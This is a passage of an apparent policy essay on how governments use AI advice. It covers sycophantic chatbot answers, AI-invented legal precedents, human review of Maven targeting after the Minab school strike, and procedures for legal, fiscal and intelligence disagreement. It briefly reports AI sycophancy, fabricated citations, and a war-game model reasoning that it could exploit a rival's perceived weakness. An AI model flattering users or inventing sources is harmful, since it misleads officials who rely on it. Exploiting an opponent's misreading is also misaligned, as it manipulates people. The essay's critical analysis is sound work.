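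Na Kyung-won, another opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Chatbots can tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. The episode fits that explanation but does not prove it. Kim Dae-cheol's test produced two quite different answers from identical words, so chance may explain some of the variation. The politicians also chose what to publish. An opposition lawmaker who got an answer that helped Lee had no reason to post it, so nearly every published answer would have suited the person who posted it even if Gemini had no tendency to agree with users. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask Gemini each side's exact question many times from fresh accounts.

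The office's defence is fairly convincing on control. If Lee had settled his view by 13 October, Gemini did not make the decision for him. But its answer was then a very weak check, because he published one supportive reply to a question he had already answered for himself. He also had reason to be wary of the answer, since in April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini sometimes gives answers that miss the question.

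Lee deserves credit for showing his source, which let others test it within hours. Han writes that when reporters asked President Trump how he used AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Inside a ministry, nobody sees the other answers the AI might have given, and a desk officer who asks only for the legal grounds for continuing the police-training programme will get those grounds without the obstacles.

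### Legal research and invented precedents

South Korea's Supreme Court surveyed 360 judges in October 2026. About 80 per cent of those who handled civil, family and administrative cases had come across false or nonexistent precedents generated by AI, according to The Korea Herald's *About 80% of Korean judges encounter AI-generated fake legal precedents* (2026). Forty-one judges had seen citations of false or nonexistent laws and regulations, and 136 said lawyers representing the parties had cited false material.

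These figures do not give an error rate for any model. The survey counts a judge who saw one bad filing among several hundred good ones the same as a judge who saw fifty, and it did not establish which systems the litigants had used. Older tests are no better a guide. fp21 cites one in which popular AI tools failed to give accurate citations 60 per cent of the time and Grok 3 failed 94 per cent of the time, but Grok 3 dates from early 2025. The survey is better evidence about people, since it shows that lawyers brought invented law to court even though checking it was part of their job.

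A ministry's legal adviser can catch an invented case most easily, because a search for it will find nothing. A real case cited for the wrong holding takes longer to catch, because she has to read it. A relevant case that the AI leaves out is harder still, because nothing in the answer prompts her to look for it. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, adds that even when a chatbot names a source, there is no reason to believe its answer came from there. The adviser therefore has to check that the source exists and supports the sentence attached to it.

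Reliable AI advice is harder to get on international law. Some of its rules come from what governments do and accept as binding, and the evidence is partly in diplomatic notes and legal opinions that governments never publish. A model cannot have been trained on these documents if its developer never had them. Public tests of how well current models research international law are hard to find, and a good score on domestic case law would not show that a model can do this research well. The legal adviser can reasonably use a model to find treaties and judgments she might have missed, but she has no comparable grounds for trusting its conclusion about what a disputed rule requires.

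### What the models do well

Most of a ministry's questions are narrower than whether to threaten another country. Pozniak and Sania propose dividing foreign policy work into limited tasks, testing a system on each one and leaving people to put the results together. One such task is finding every mention of a police unit in sixty reports, which a second person can check by searching a sample by hand and counting what the model missed. Even in a sceptical essay, fp21 acknowledges that language models show promise at finding patterns in large collections of data.

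The multiple-choice tests probably make models look cruder than they are. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of questions, the models did so in 14 of the 24 arms control answers. In all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as many diplomats would. In a quarter of the answers written for China, the models took account of its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which suggests they drew on relevant knowledge about the country.

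Current models have also given sensible assessments of a real war. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes how models assessed the conflict with Iran as it unfolded. After the damage to the Natanz nuclear facility in early March, the models rated an actual nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats much more plausible, a distinction an official could have used. Gemini 3.1 Flash did worse at assessing whether Iran would formally withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Its assessment seems to have rested on the assumption that fighting would quickly override diplomatic caution.

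Models may be most useful to a leader in a crisis for describing how the other side sees things. Payne draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who showed how leaders misread their adversaries' intentions and so let harmless beginnings spiral into hostility. A government that moves troops to protect itself may not notice that it has frightened its neighbour. The models in Payne's games reasoned without prompting about how their opponents might read their actions. One wrote, "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit."

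The second half of that sentence is a warning, since the model inferred what its rival might think and used this to gain an advantage. More helpfully, an official could ask a model for several ways the neighbour might read a troop movement and what each reading would lead it to fear. Specialists on the country could then judge which were realistic. Payne's games cannot show whether this would help leaders understand their adversaries more accurately, because no human leaders took part.

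### One answer and an average

A model's overall test score can be much higher than its accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a test has 900 routine questions, of which the model gets 99 per cent right, and 100 questions about unfamiliar situations, of which it gets 60 per cent right. It scores 951 out of 1,000, or about 95 per cent. But an official who asks it about an unfamiliar crisis has a 60 per cent chance of a correct answer, and a wrong answer will be just as fluent as a right one.

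Ministers also tend to get unfamiliar questions, because the officials below them settle the routine ones. A test built from past cases will usually contain too few of the situations where a minister most needs advice.

Small error rates add up within a document as well. If a submission contains 20 factual claims and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67 per cent (0.98^20). About one submission in three would therefore contain at least one error. This assumes the errors are independent. If one misread cable produces several of them, fewer submissions will be faulty, but those that are will contain more errors.

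Average accuracy helps a ministry decide which system to buy and which tasks to give it. But an official needs the source behind a particular answer to know whether it is right, and a forecast has no such source.

When an answer is hard to find, Bryson tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask several people from different fields. In a crisis, comparing models would often expose a doubtful recommendation. In the test of eight models on nuclear questions, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. Agreement between models is less informative than disagreement. All eight almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons. That may be good advice, or it may reflect texts that all of them learned from, and their makers do not disclose enough about the training for an outsider to tell.

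## What should happen when the AI, lawyers, experts and ministers disagree?

A minister can't settle conflicting advice by counting votes, because support from four advisers doesn't resolve a lawyer's objection that a measure is illegal. Long before AI, governments had separate procedures for disputes about law, money, policy and facts. Most of these procedures depend on a person who has to give an answer and live with the consequences, so they need some adjustment when one of the advisers is an AI system.

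### The Attorney General and the Iraq war

In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. British ministers needed to know whether they could lawfully use force if Iraq failed to comply, or would first need a second resolution from the Council. Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, had to answer that question. He was both the government's chief legal adviser and a member of the government.

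The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action* uses minutes, letters and testimony to reconstruct what followed. On 11 November Goldsmith told Tony Blair's chief of staff that he was not at all optimistic about the legal position, and offered to advise straight away. The chief of staff suggested a meeting before Christmas. Officials sent Goldsmith a formal request in December but made clear that he should not reply immediately. He gave Blair a draft on 14 January and, as instructed, did not send it to the Foreign Secretary or the Defence Secretary.

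Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, did not wait for Goldsmith before warning the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, on 24 January that using force without the Council's authority would amount to the crime of aggression. Straw wrote back, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." He argued that international law was uncertain and that no international court would resolve the question as a domestic court would. Goldsmith then reminded Straw that government lawyers must give the advice they believe in, and that a minister who disputes it should ask the Law Officers (the Attorney General and his deputy) for an opinion.

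Straw later told the Inquiry that a minister bound by whatever a departmental lawyer wrote would no longer be responsible for his own decisions, though a ruling from the Attorney General would have ended the matter. Wood thought everyone should be more scrupulous because no court would correct a mistake. Straw was right about who had the last word, but that person should use it as carefully as Wood advised.

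Goldsmith's view changed over the next few weeks. After meeting American government lawyers in Washington on 10 February, he accepted for the first time, in draft advice, that there was "a reasonable case" for acting without a second resolution. In his formal advice of 7 March, he kept that conclusion but called a second resolution the safest course and warned that a court might well disagree with him. The head of the armed forces and the government's senior civil service lawyer then asked for a clear answer on behalf of the people who would have to carry out the policy. On 13 March, Goldsmith decided that the "better view" was that force would be lawful.

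Lord Goldsmith's conclusion depended on Iraq having in fact failed to take its final opportunity. In his advice of 7 March he had asked for hard evidence of this and said that the views of the international weapons inspectors would be highly significant. On 14 March his office asked Blair's office to confirm that Iraq was in breach. Blair's private secretary, Matthew Rycroft, replied the next day that this was the Prime Minister's "unequivocal view". The Inquiry found that Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence for that view.

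When the Cabinet met on 17 March, ministers received a short statement of the government's legal position. Iain Macleod, a lawyer who helped prepare the public case, told the Iraq Inquiry that the team had been in "advocacy mode". The Cabinet did not receive the advice of 7 March, which set out the arguments on both sides. None of the ministers who had read that advice asked why Goldsmith had changed his mind. The Inquiry concluded that the Cabinet was not misled but should have known about the legal uncertainties. It took no view on whether the war was legal. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, called the way the government reached its legal position "far from satisfactory", according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*.

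The procedure protected Wood's freedom to tell a minister something unwelcome. But the people who wanted the Attorney General's answer controlled when he gave it and who read it, and one of them supplied the fact it depended on.

AI makes some of this easier to repeat. Sir Franklin Berman, who had held Wood's post before him, told the Inquiry that letting ministers "shop around" for the most convenient legal view was "a recipe for chaos". Straw's disagreement with his lawyer left a written record because he had to exchange letters with other people. A minister can now ask a chatbot the same question a dozen times in private, and South Korean politicians have shown how much the answers can vary. An AI model could also have answered the request of 14 March within seconds with a fluent page of evidence. The page would have looked like considered advice, which Blair never asked for.

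A ministry can still use AI to find treaties or to list arguments against its own position. But AI output on a point of law should reach the minister only with the legal adviser's response. When a legal opinion depends on a fact, the lawyer should also ask which official vouches for that fact.

### A written order to spend money

Britain has a neater procedure for disputes about money. The top civil servant in each department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. According to *Directions overview*, spending has to meet four tests: regularity (legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a minister wants to proceed with a plan that fails one of them, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction. Once the minister gives it, the accounting officer carries out the plan and the minister bears the responsibility.

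Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish these directions, and it collects them on a page called *Ministerial Directions*. When one has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and says when the confidentiality should end, according to a Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

In April 2022 Rycroft, by then the top official at the Home Office, told the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, that he lacked evidence that sending asylum seekers to Rwanda would deter enough others to be good value for money. She directed him to proceed. People who think her decision was wrong can still see the merit of the procedure, because she did not have to pretend that her officials agreed with her and Rycroft did not have to resign or change his estimate.

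This would work much the same way if the doubts had started with an AI forecast, provided the accounting officer had checked the forecast and adopted it as his own. A forecast that raises no doubts is more dangerous, because an accounting officer who accepts an AI estimate that a scheme is good value will never ask for a direction. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/25 Update to Managing Public Money and Accounting officer assessments* (2025) drew accounting officers' attention to new material on the use of models, which in government usually means the forecasts and spreadsheets behind spending plans. Accounting officers would be wise to apply that material to language models too.

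Ministerial directions cover only spending, but some of the most serious foreign policy decisions cost almost nothing. A ministry could use a similar procedure for disagreements about facts. A minister who wants to act against a technical assessment would sign a one-sentence statement saying so, and the specialists would not change their assessment. The minister's signature should not override an objection that the action is illegal.

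### Split memos and the Dissent Channel

The US State Department requires colleagues to try to settle a dissent before it goes to someone senior to both sides. The officials handling the paper try first, then their offices and bureaus. If that fails, the senior officials' assistants must make sure the differences appear clearly, either in a separate memo or in a "split" memo that sets out both positions. The dissenting office may also take its case directly to the person who will decide.

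A split memo protects an objection from being summarised by the people it is aimed at. The objecting office should therefore write its own half, and nobody should use AI to merge the two halves or soften their differences.

An AI system should not get half of a memo to itself. The department's rules also cover offices that have useful information but only a side interest in the matter. Such an office does not necessarily clear the paper, but the people who do must be told if it disagrees. AI output should have roughly this status. The drafter should disclose when the ministry's tool contradicts the recommendation, but the tool's agreement should never count as a clearance. One reason is that software, unlike an office, has nothing to lose if it clears a bad paper. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucratic accountability works on people because they care about penalties such as losing rank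 or a job.

Individual diplomats have had another route since 1971, when the State Department created the Dissent Channel in response to the Vietnam War. The department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) rules let any American employee send a policy objection that would reach the Secretary of State, without a supervisor's clearance. The department had to acknowledge it within two working days and normally reply within 30 to 60. Anyone who retaliated faced discipline. The department's current manual still allows dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty".

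US diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). Only a handful changed policy, The Foreign Service Journal (2017) reported, though some influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. The channel therefore works mostly as a protected record of disagreement. Because replies are due in weeks, it could not stop a decision that a minister had to make the same day.

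It also depends on people believing the promise of protection. *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a survey by the diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association, found that 77 per cent of respondents were concerned about a new "fidelity" category in their performance reviews. The union is in dispute with the administration, and its members chose whether to answer. The State Department told Axios, in *Dangerously low* (2025), that Secretary Rubio values candid insights. But AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets* relays a New York Times report that the department no longer tells new staff about the channel. *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership* (Heckman, 2026) reports that about 97 per cent of respondents to the union's next survey, a year later, said morale had declined.

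A minister whose staff are afraid to disagree might ask an AI system for objections instead. This has some value, since the system can list arguments against a policy that staff might hold back to protect their careers. But it cannot report what an embassy's contacts said if nobody dared to write it down, and the minister can delete its objections without anyone noticing. fp21 points out that the experts best able to check AI output may also be the easiest to cut. A ministry that lost them would have few people who could judge whether the system's objections were sound.

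### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies have the most exact rules for describing doubt. American analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The standards separate likelihood (how probable something is) from confidence (how well supported that judgement is). "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

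The likelihood of an event is separate from an analyst's confidence in that estimate. An analyst who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is even. She might also judge from one untested source that a coup is likely, but have low confidence in that judgement. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025) describes how Britain separates the two, using a "Probability Yardstick" for likelihood and "Analytical Confidence Ratings" for the grounds behind the judgement.

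The United States and Britain also have rules on disagreement. American analysts must tell readers about significant differences between agencies and explain any change from an earlier judgement. Nobody gave the British Cabinet such an explanation on 17 March 2003. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) asks analysts to include contradictory information that significantly affects a judgement, and to distinguish what they know from what they assume. American analysts who think politics has distorted an assessment can complain within their own agency and then to an independent ombuds.

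When an AI tool puts the chance of an event at 90 per cent, it gives a likelihood without a confidence level. Even if the tool prints "high confidence", somebody still has to check what data went in and how often the tool has been right before. If only six in ten of the events it rated at 90 per cent happened, the analyst should read its 90 as about 60. Many foreign policy questions have too few past cases to work this out, and the confidence level is then low, however high the percentage.

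None of this is a reason to keep AI away from analysts. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* argues that refusing to use it could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, since analysts would miss patterns in data they cannot read by hand. That is a good argument for letting analysts search with the tool, but it does not mean the minister needs to see the tool's percentage before an analyst has examined it.

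### An invented case: six hours after an attack on hospitals

In this invented case, malicious software shuts down the computers of several hospitals at noon. The foreign minister wants to announce a response before she leaves at six for a summit. Her officials propose publicly blaming a particular state, expelling two of its diplomats and disabling computer servers on its territory as a countermeasure.

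The ministry's AI tool gives a 90 per cent probability that the attackers were a hacking group with ties to that state's military intelligence service. The national cyber agency also thinks this group was probably responsible, with moderate confidence. Its analysts put the probability at 75 per cent when asked for a number. The legal adviser objects to the countermeasures.

It would be a mistake to treat this as one decision on one package, because the law asks for something different before each step.

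Expelling the diplomats requires no proof. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 allows a host state to declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time without explaining why. The other state will probably expel two diplomats in return, but that is a political consequence for the minister to weigh.

No treaty sets a standard of proof for publicly blaming a state, though a UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that such accusations should be substantiated. The minister can also choose words that fit the evidence. "Hackers with links to that state's military intelligence attacked our hospitals" is a weaker claim than "that state attacked our hospitals". An options paper that offered only "blame" or "stay silent" would leave out the weaker claim.

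Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, but which a state may take to make another state stop breaking it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the accepted conditions in 2001. The target must be a state responsible for a wrongful act, and the response must be proportionate. The injured state should normally first call on the other state to stop and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. According to the Commission's commentary, a government that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If it targets the wrong state, it may itself have broken the law.

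The lawyer's objection is about that responsibility. A state is normally responsible for private hackers only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, and this group also extorts money for its own profit. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the state directed the attack if this group carried it out. Even if we accept the AI's 90 per cent estimate that the group was responsible, the chance that the group attacked at the state's direction is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. The lawyer can accept the AI tool's estimate and still object, because it covers only who carried out the attack and not who ordered it.

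### Counting the same evidence twice

The minister's aide sees two reports pointing to the same group and concludes that the case must be stronger than 90 per cent. Whether he is right depends on where the reports came from.

Analysts can combine evidence using odds. Suppose that, before anyone saw the evidence, the group was as likely to be guilty as not, or odds of 1 to 1. A likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the group is guilty than if it is not. Moving from even odds to 90 per cent takes a ratio of 9 (90 divided by 10), and moving from even odds to 75 per cent takes a ratio of 3 (75 divided by 25). If the AI tool and the agency used independent evidence, the two ratios multiply, giving odds of 1 × 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

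Then a duty officer calls the agency and learns that its analysts worked from the same server logs as the AI tool. The AI's estimate already takes account of those logs, so the analysts' reading of them adds almost no new evidence.

| What the agency's report adds | Its likelihood ratio | Combined odds | Probability | Chance of blaming the wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% | 1 in 28 |
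| A little evidence of its own | 1.5 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% | about 1 in 15 |
| Only the same logs | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 |

The difference between 96 and 90 per cent looks small, but the chance of accusing the wrong group has nearly tripled.

The starting odds can also hide double counting. The tool may have started at 3 to 1 because this group had carried out three of the last four attacks on hospitals. In that case, the logs only tripled the odds to reach the same 9 to 1. If an official then adds, "and remember, this group has done it before", she counts the group's history twice.

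When the AI tool and the agency rely on the same evidence, they can also make the same mistakes. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted traces in their software that pointed to North Korea, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. If someone had planted the hospital logs, the AI tool and the agency would both be wrong, and their agreement would make the error more convincing.

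Averaging the two figures to get about 83 per cent would be no better, because it would lower the estimate even if the agency had strong evidence of its own. fp21 cites a 2024 review of many experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and did especially poorly at making decisions. Asking the agency what evidence it has that the AI tool did not see is more useful. An intercepted message between the hackers and an intelligence officer would be independent of the logs. It would also be evidence on the lawyer's question, which nobody could answer from the logs.

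### Who may block and who may only advise

A ministry should settle these roles before the first crisis. In the report edited by Erskine, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams recommend identifying and documenting which responsibilities belong to people and which to systems, because organisations often misunderstand or exaggerate what their AI tools can do. In the hospital case, the roles could be divided as follows.

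| Question | Who may block | Who only advises | Who settles a dispute | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the countermeasures lawful? | The legal adviser | The AI tool, the cyber agency, policy officials | The government's chief law officer | The question, the facts the lawyer assumed, the answer and any doubts |
| Who carried out the attack, and on whose orders? | The head of the cyber agency, but only over wording that claims the agency's support | The AI tool, other agencies | The head of the cyber agency, with dissents attached | Likelihood, confidence, the sources each report used, the AI output |
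| Should the government expel or accuse, and when? | Nobody, if the step is lawful | Everyone | The minister | Her choice, her reasons and the objections she overruled |
| Is any spending proper? | The accounting officer, until the minister gives a written direction | Finance staff | The minister, in writing | The direction |

The AI tool has only an advisory role, but the ministry should not ignore its output. If that output contradicts the lawyer or the agency, someone responsible for that question should respond in the file, even if only in one line. An official who thinks the tool is right and her colleagues are wrong can adopt its argument and dissent in her own name.

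The minister cannot change the 63 per cent estimate by pointing to the summit. She may ask the agency whether it can be more certain by six o'clock, and the agency may assign more analysts, but it should change the estimate only if it finds new evidence or a mistake in the old analysis. The file should record both her request and the reply, so that anyone who later sees that the agency's confidence rose from moderate to high at half past five can find out why.

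She has a good response available before she leaves. She can expel the two diplomats, say that hackers linked to the state's military intelligence probably attacked the hospitals, and call on the state to stop them. She would hold off on countermeasures until there is better evidence about who gave the orders. The public demand is useful in the meantime because the law normally requires one before countermeasures.

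If the minister thinks the lawyer is too cautious, she can telephone the chief law officer. Both should know in advance how strong the legal case must be. Goldsmith noted in 2003 that Britain had joined earlier military operations on advice that their legality was "no more than reasonably arguable". For countermeasures, a ministry would do better to insist on advice that the "better view" is that they are lawful, because its own country will have broken the law if the argument fails. The law officer also needs to hear the lawyer's doubts in full, and the minister should see them even if the final answer is yes.

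### Delay and government by lawyers

Ministers may complain that this process is too slow, and according to the State Department's own rules, overly burdensome clearances can do as much harm as no coordination. In the hospital case, though, the phone call that revealed the shared logs might take ten minutes, and splitting the decision saves time. If officials sent the minister one package, they would have to hold the expulsions and the announcement until the lawyer was satisfied about the servers.

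The complaint is harder to answer if the attack is still going on and disabling the servers would get the hospitals working again. Patients could die while the agency looks for proof of who gave the orders. Even then, a good lawyer can do more than refuse. International law has a separate, narrow plea of necessity, which does not require proof that a state was responsible for the attack. It can cover an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, provided that the act does not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. Goldsmith told Straw that government lawyers should be "positive and constructive" in finding lawful means, and the file should show whether the lawyer looked for any. Decisions that must be made within minutes need arrangements made beforehand.

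The Iraq record suggests that ministers can cause much of the delay in getting legal advice. Goldsmith offered his advice on 11 November but did not give it formally until 7 March, almost four months later, because Blair's office had not wanted it sooner. By then troops were waiting, and the armed forces needed a clear answer within days. Ministers who ask early leave themselves time to change the plan if the lawyer says no.

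The legal adviser's authority covers only the law, which helps answer Straw's worry about giving lawyers too much power. In the hospital case, the adviser can stop the ministry from disabling the servers, but has no say in whether expelling diplomats is wise, how angry the statement should sound or whether to make it before the summit. Some lawyers will present their dislike of a policy as a point of law. To make that harder, the ministry can require lawyers to state, in every objection, the rule they rely on and the fact that would change their answer. Here the lawyer would write that countermeasures can be taken only against a responsible state, and that evidence of orders from the state's officers would remove the objection. The chief law officer can review this in minutes, and the cyber agency knows what evidence to look for.

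Before the Iraq war, Blair had more power than the government's lawyer and little reason to ask for legal advice early. A minister who can get a legal-sounding paper from a chatbot at any hour has even less reason to do so.

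## How can people keep control when they have only minutes or hours?

Suppose a bomb explodes in a railway station, and an interior ministry's AI tool searches travel records for accomplices. Each hour it proposes 120 people for arrest or for a watch list. Three officials share the work of approving these proposals. A proper check takes one official five minutes, so together they can check 36 proposals an hour. The other 84, or 70 per cent, go unchecked. If the officials look at all 120, they can spend only 90 seconds on each one.

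If the officials spend ninety seconds on each proposal, the file looks better because every proposal has a human approval, but it doesn't show which ones an official understood. If they spend five minutes on each, the queue reaches 336 people after four hours. Clearing it would take them more than nine hours, even if the tool produced no new proposals. Seven more officials would be enough to keep up, but the queue would grow again if the ministry bought a faster tool.

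Haste also gives fewer people a say. Emergency rules like the State Department's, which let an office skip normal clearance, are sensible, but an office left out may know something important that the others don't. In the police-training case, a reviewer with 90 seconds could see that a summary made sense, but did not have time to call the embassy and ask which unit had beaten the detainees.

### Maven in the war with Iran

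The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is probably the largest public example of people approving AI proposals at speed. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications in one display, and suggests which unit should attack a target and with which weapons. With Anthropic's Claude added, Maven could rank targets by importance and produce a new list within minutes of a strike.

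In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps, but he didn't define them, and a timeline of seconds can hardly include a person reading a file.

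Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Public figures are hard to find for how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or how many they rejected. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in a day is about 42 an hour, so four reviewers working at a time could have spent five minutes on each. Spending an hour on each would have required 42 reviewers at a time. Planners had probably also chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war.

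On that first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to a UN fact-finding mission. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that included interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, did not assess the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

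How much Maven contributed is still in dispute. In March, American officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings. These accounts can be reconciled, since one person can fail to update a record, software can pass on the outdated record, and another person can approve the result.

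More time would not have helped a reviewer who looked only at the same record. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. At Minab, the record's age was a good reason to question it. Software could show that age beside every proposal.

A bill in Congress would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would force a second look, but an outdated military map would meet the requirement, so the bill would do more good if the source also had to be recent. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the US command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This will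 help only if the AI checks new images as well as the old records.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigators thought that the crew, who expected an attack, might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation. The captain of a nearby frigate was watching the same aircraft and judged it to be no threat.

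At Minab, people seem to have accepted a machine's wrong recommendation, whereas the crew of the Vincennes rejected correct data. An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but not the school at Minab. An order to the crew to trust their own judgement would not have saved the airliner.

The deadlines differed too. The captain of the Vincennes believed that a fighter was closing in and that he had only minutes. The school was in a fixed place, and the United States chose the day of its attack. Foreign ministries also often set their own deadlines, for example by scheduling a summit or a press conference. An official who receives an urgent request should ask who set the deadline and what would happen if the ministry missed it.

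In October 2026 Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in warfare. According to UN News' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026), he said AI was shortening the time between finding a target and striking it, and that opaque systems raised the risk of error and unintended escalation. His warning also covered nuclear decisions. The Iran war supports his point about pace, but it is less clear that people judged well when they did more of the work themselves. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies current practice can speed up such errors.

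### Why speed can be worth having

Delay can also kill people. When the war began, Iranian air defences threatened American aircraft, and people needed 20 to 30 minutes to pass a top-secret warning to a crew. A small team used AI to convert the warnings to a lower classification and deliver them in two or three seconds. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley said this had "saved a lot of aircraft". He gave no number, and Iran had shot down two American aircraft by the time he spoke. Still, a warning about a missile battery is nearly useless if it arrives half an hour late. A foreign ministry has the same problem when it must tell its citizens which road out of a city is still safe.

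People also leave a lot of information unchecked when they work slowly. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command until 2019, said his staff often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Nobody counted those unread reports as failures of human control, though an important fact could be lost among them as easily as among 84 unchecked proposals.

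AI could also give a minister more time to think. Suppose she must decide within eight hours, and her officials need five of them to gather and translate the reports, which leaves her three. If AI cuts that work to one hour, she has seven. This is the best argument for fast tools in a ministry, but it holds only if nobody shortens the deadline or fills the extra hours with more proposals.

In Iran, much of the saved time seems to have gone into more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces. There is little sign that faster targeting protected civilians either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early American use of military AI in Somalia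 and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

### Work for the quiet weeks

A ministry can settle many legal questions before a crisis. For example, its lawyers could agree in advance what evidence they would accept that a foreign state ordered a cyberattack on the country's hospitals. This takes weeks of legal work on events that may never happen. The real event will also differ from the imagined one, and hurried officials may bend the facts to fit the prepared legal opinion. Each opinion should therefore list the facts it depends on, and the lawyer on duty should confirm them before anyone acts on it.

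Limits that a ministry sets for itself are easy to loosen under pressure. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that officials can reinterpret, waive or "quietly revise" Pentagon directives without Congress. A statute is harder to loosen, but lawmakers may take months to correct a bad one. The bill on AI-generated targets exempts missile defence, presumably because there is too little time to find a second source during an attack. A ministry without a statute can at least require anyone who changes a limit to sign the change and give a reason.

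It can also rank decisions by how hard they are to undo. In the railway bombing, suppose 12 of the 120 hourly proposals are for arrests and 108 are for the watch list. The officials could spend ten minutes on each arrest, which uses 120 of their 180 minutes. They could use the remaining 60 minutes to check 12 of the watch-list proposals, chosen at random, but the other 96 people would go on the list unchecked.

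If one watch-list proposal in twenty is wrong, the tool makes about five wrong proposals an hour, and the sample will on average catch fewer than one of them. The ministry can defend this only if listing leads to nothing worse than extra questions and someone reviews the names the next day. Until that review, people wrongly listed can face those extra questions. Officials should also sort proposals by the action proposed, which anyone can see, rather than by the tool's own estimate of how serious each case is, because a single error in that estimate could send an arrest through without a check.

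When an urgent case allows it, the ministry should take a reversible step before an irreversible one. It can freeze a suspect's bank account for 48 hours before trying to confiscate the money, or call an ambassador home for consultations before breaking off relations. But a step that is easy to cancel can still have lasting effects. For example, a neighbour may answer a precautionary military alert with an alert of its own. Temporary measures also tend to last because nobody is in a hurry to decide to lift them, so they should expire automatically unless a person renews them.

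### If nobody answers

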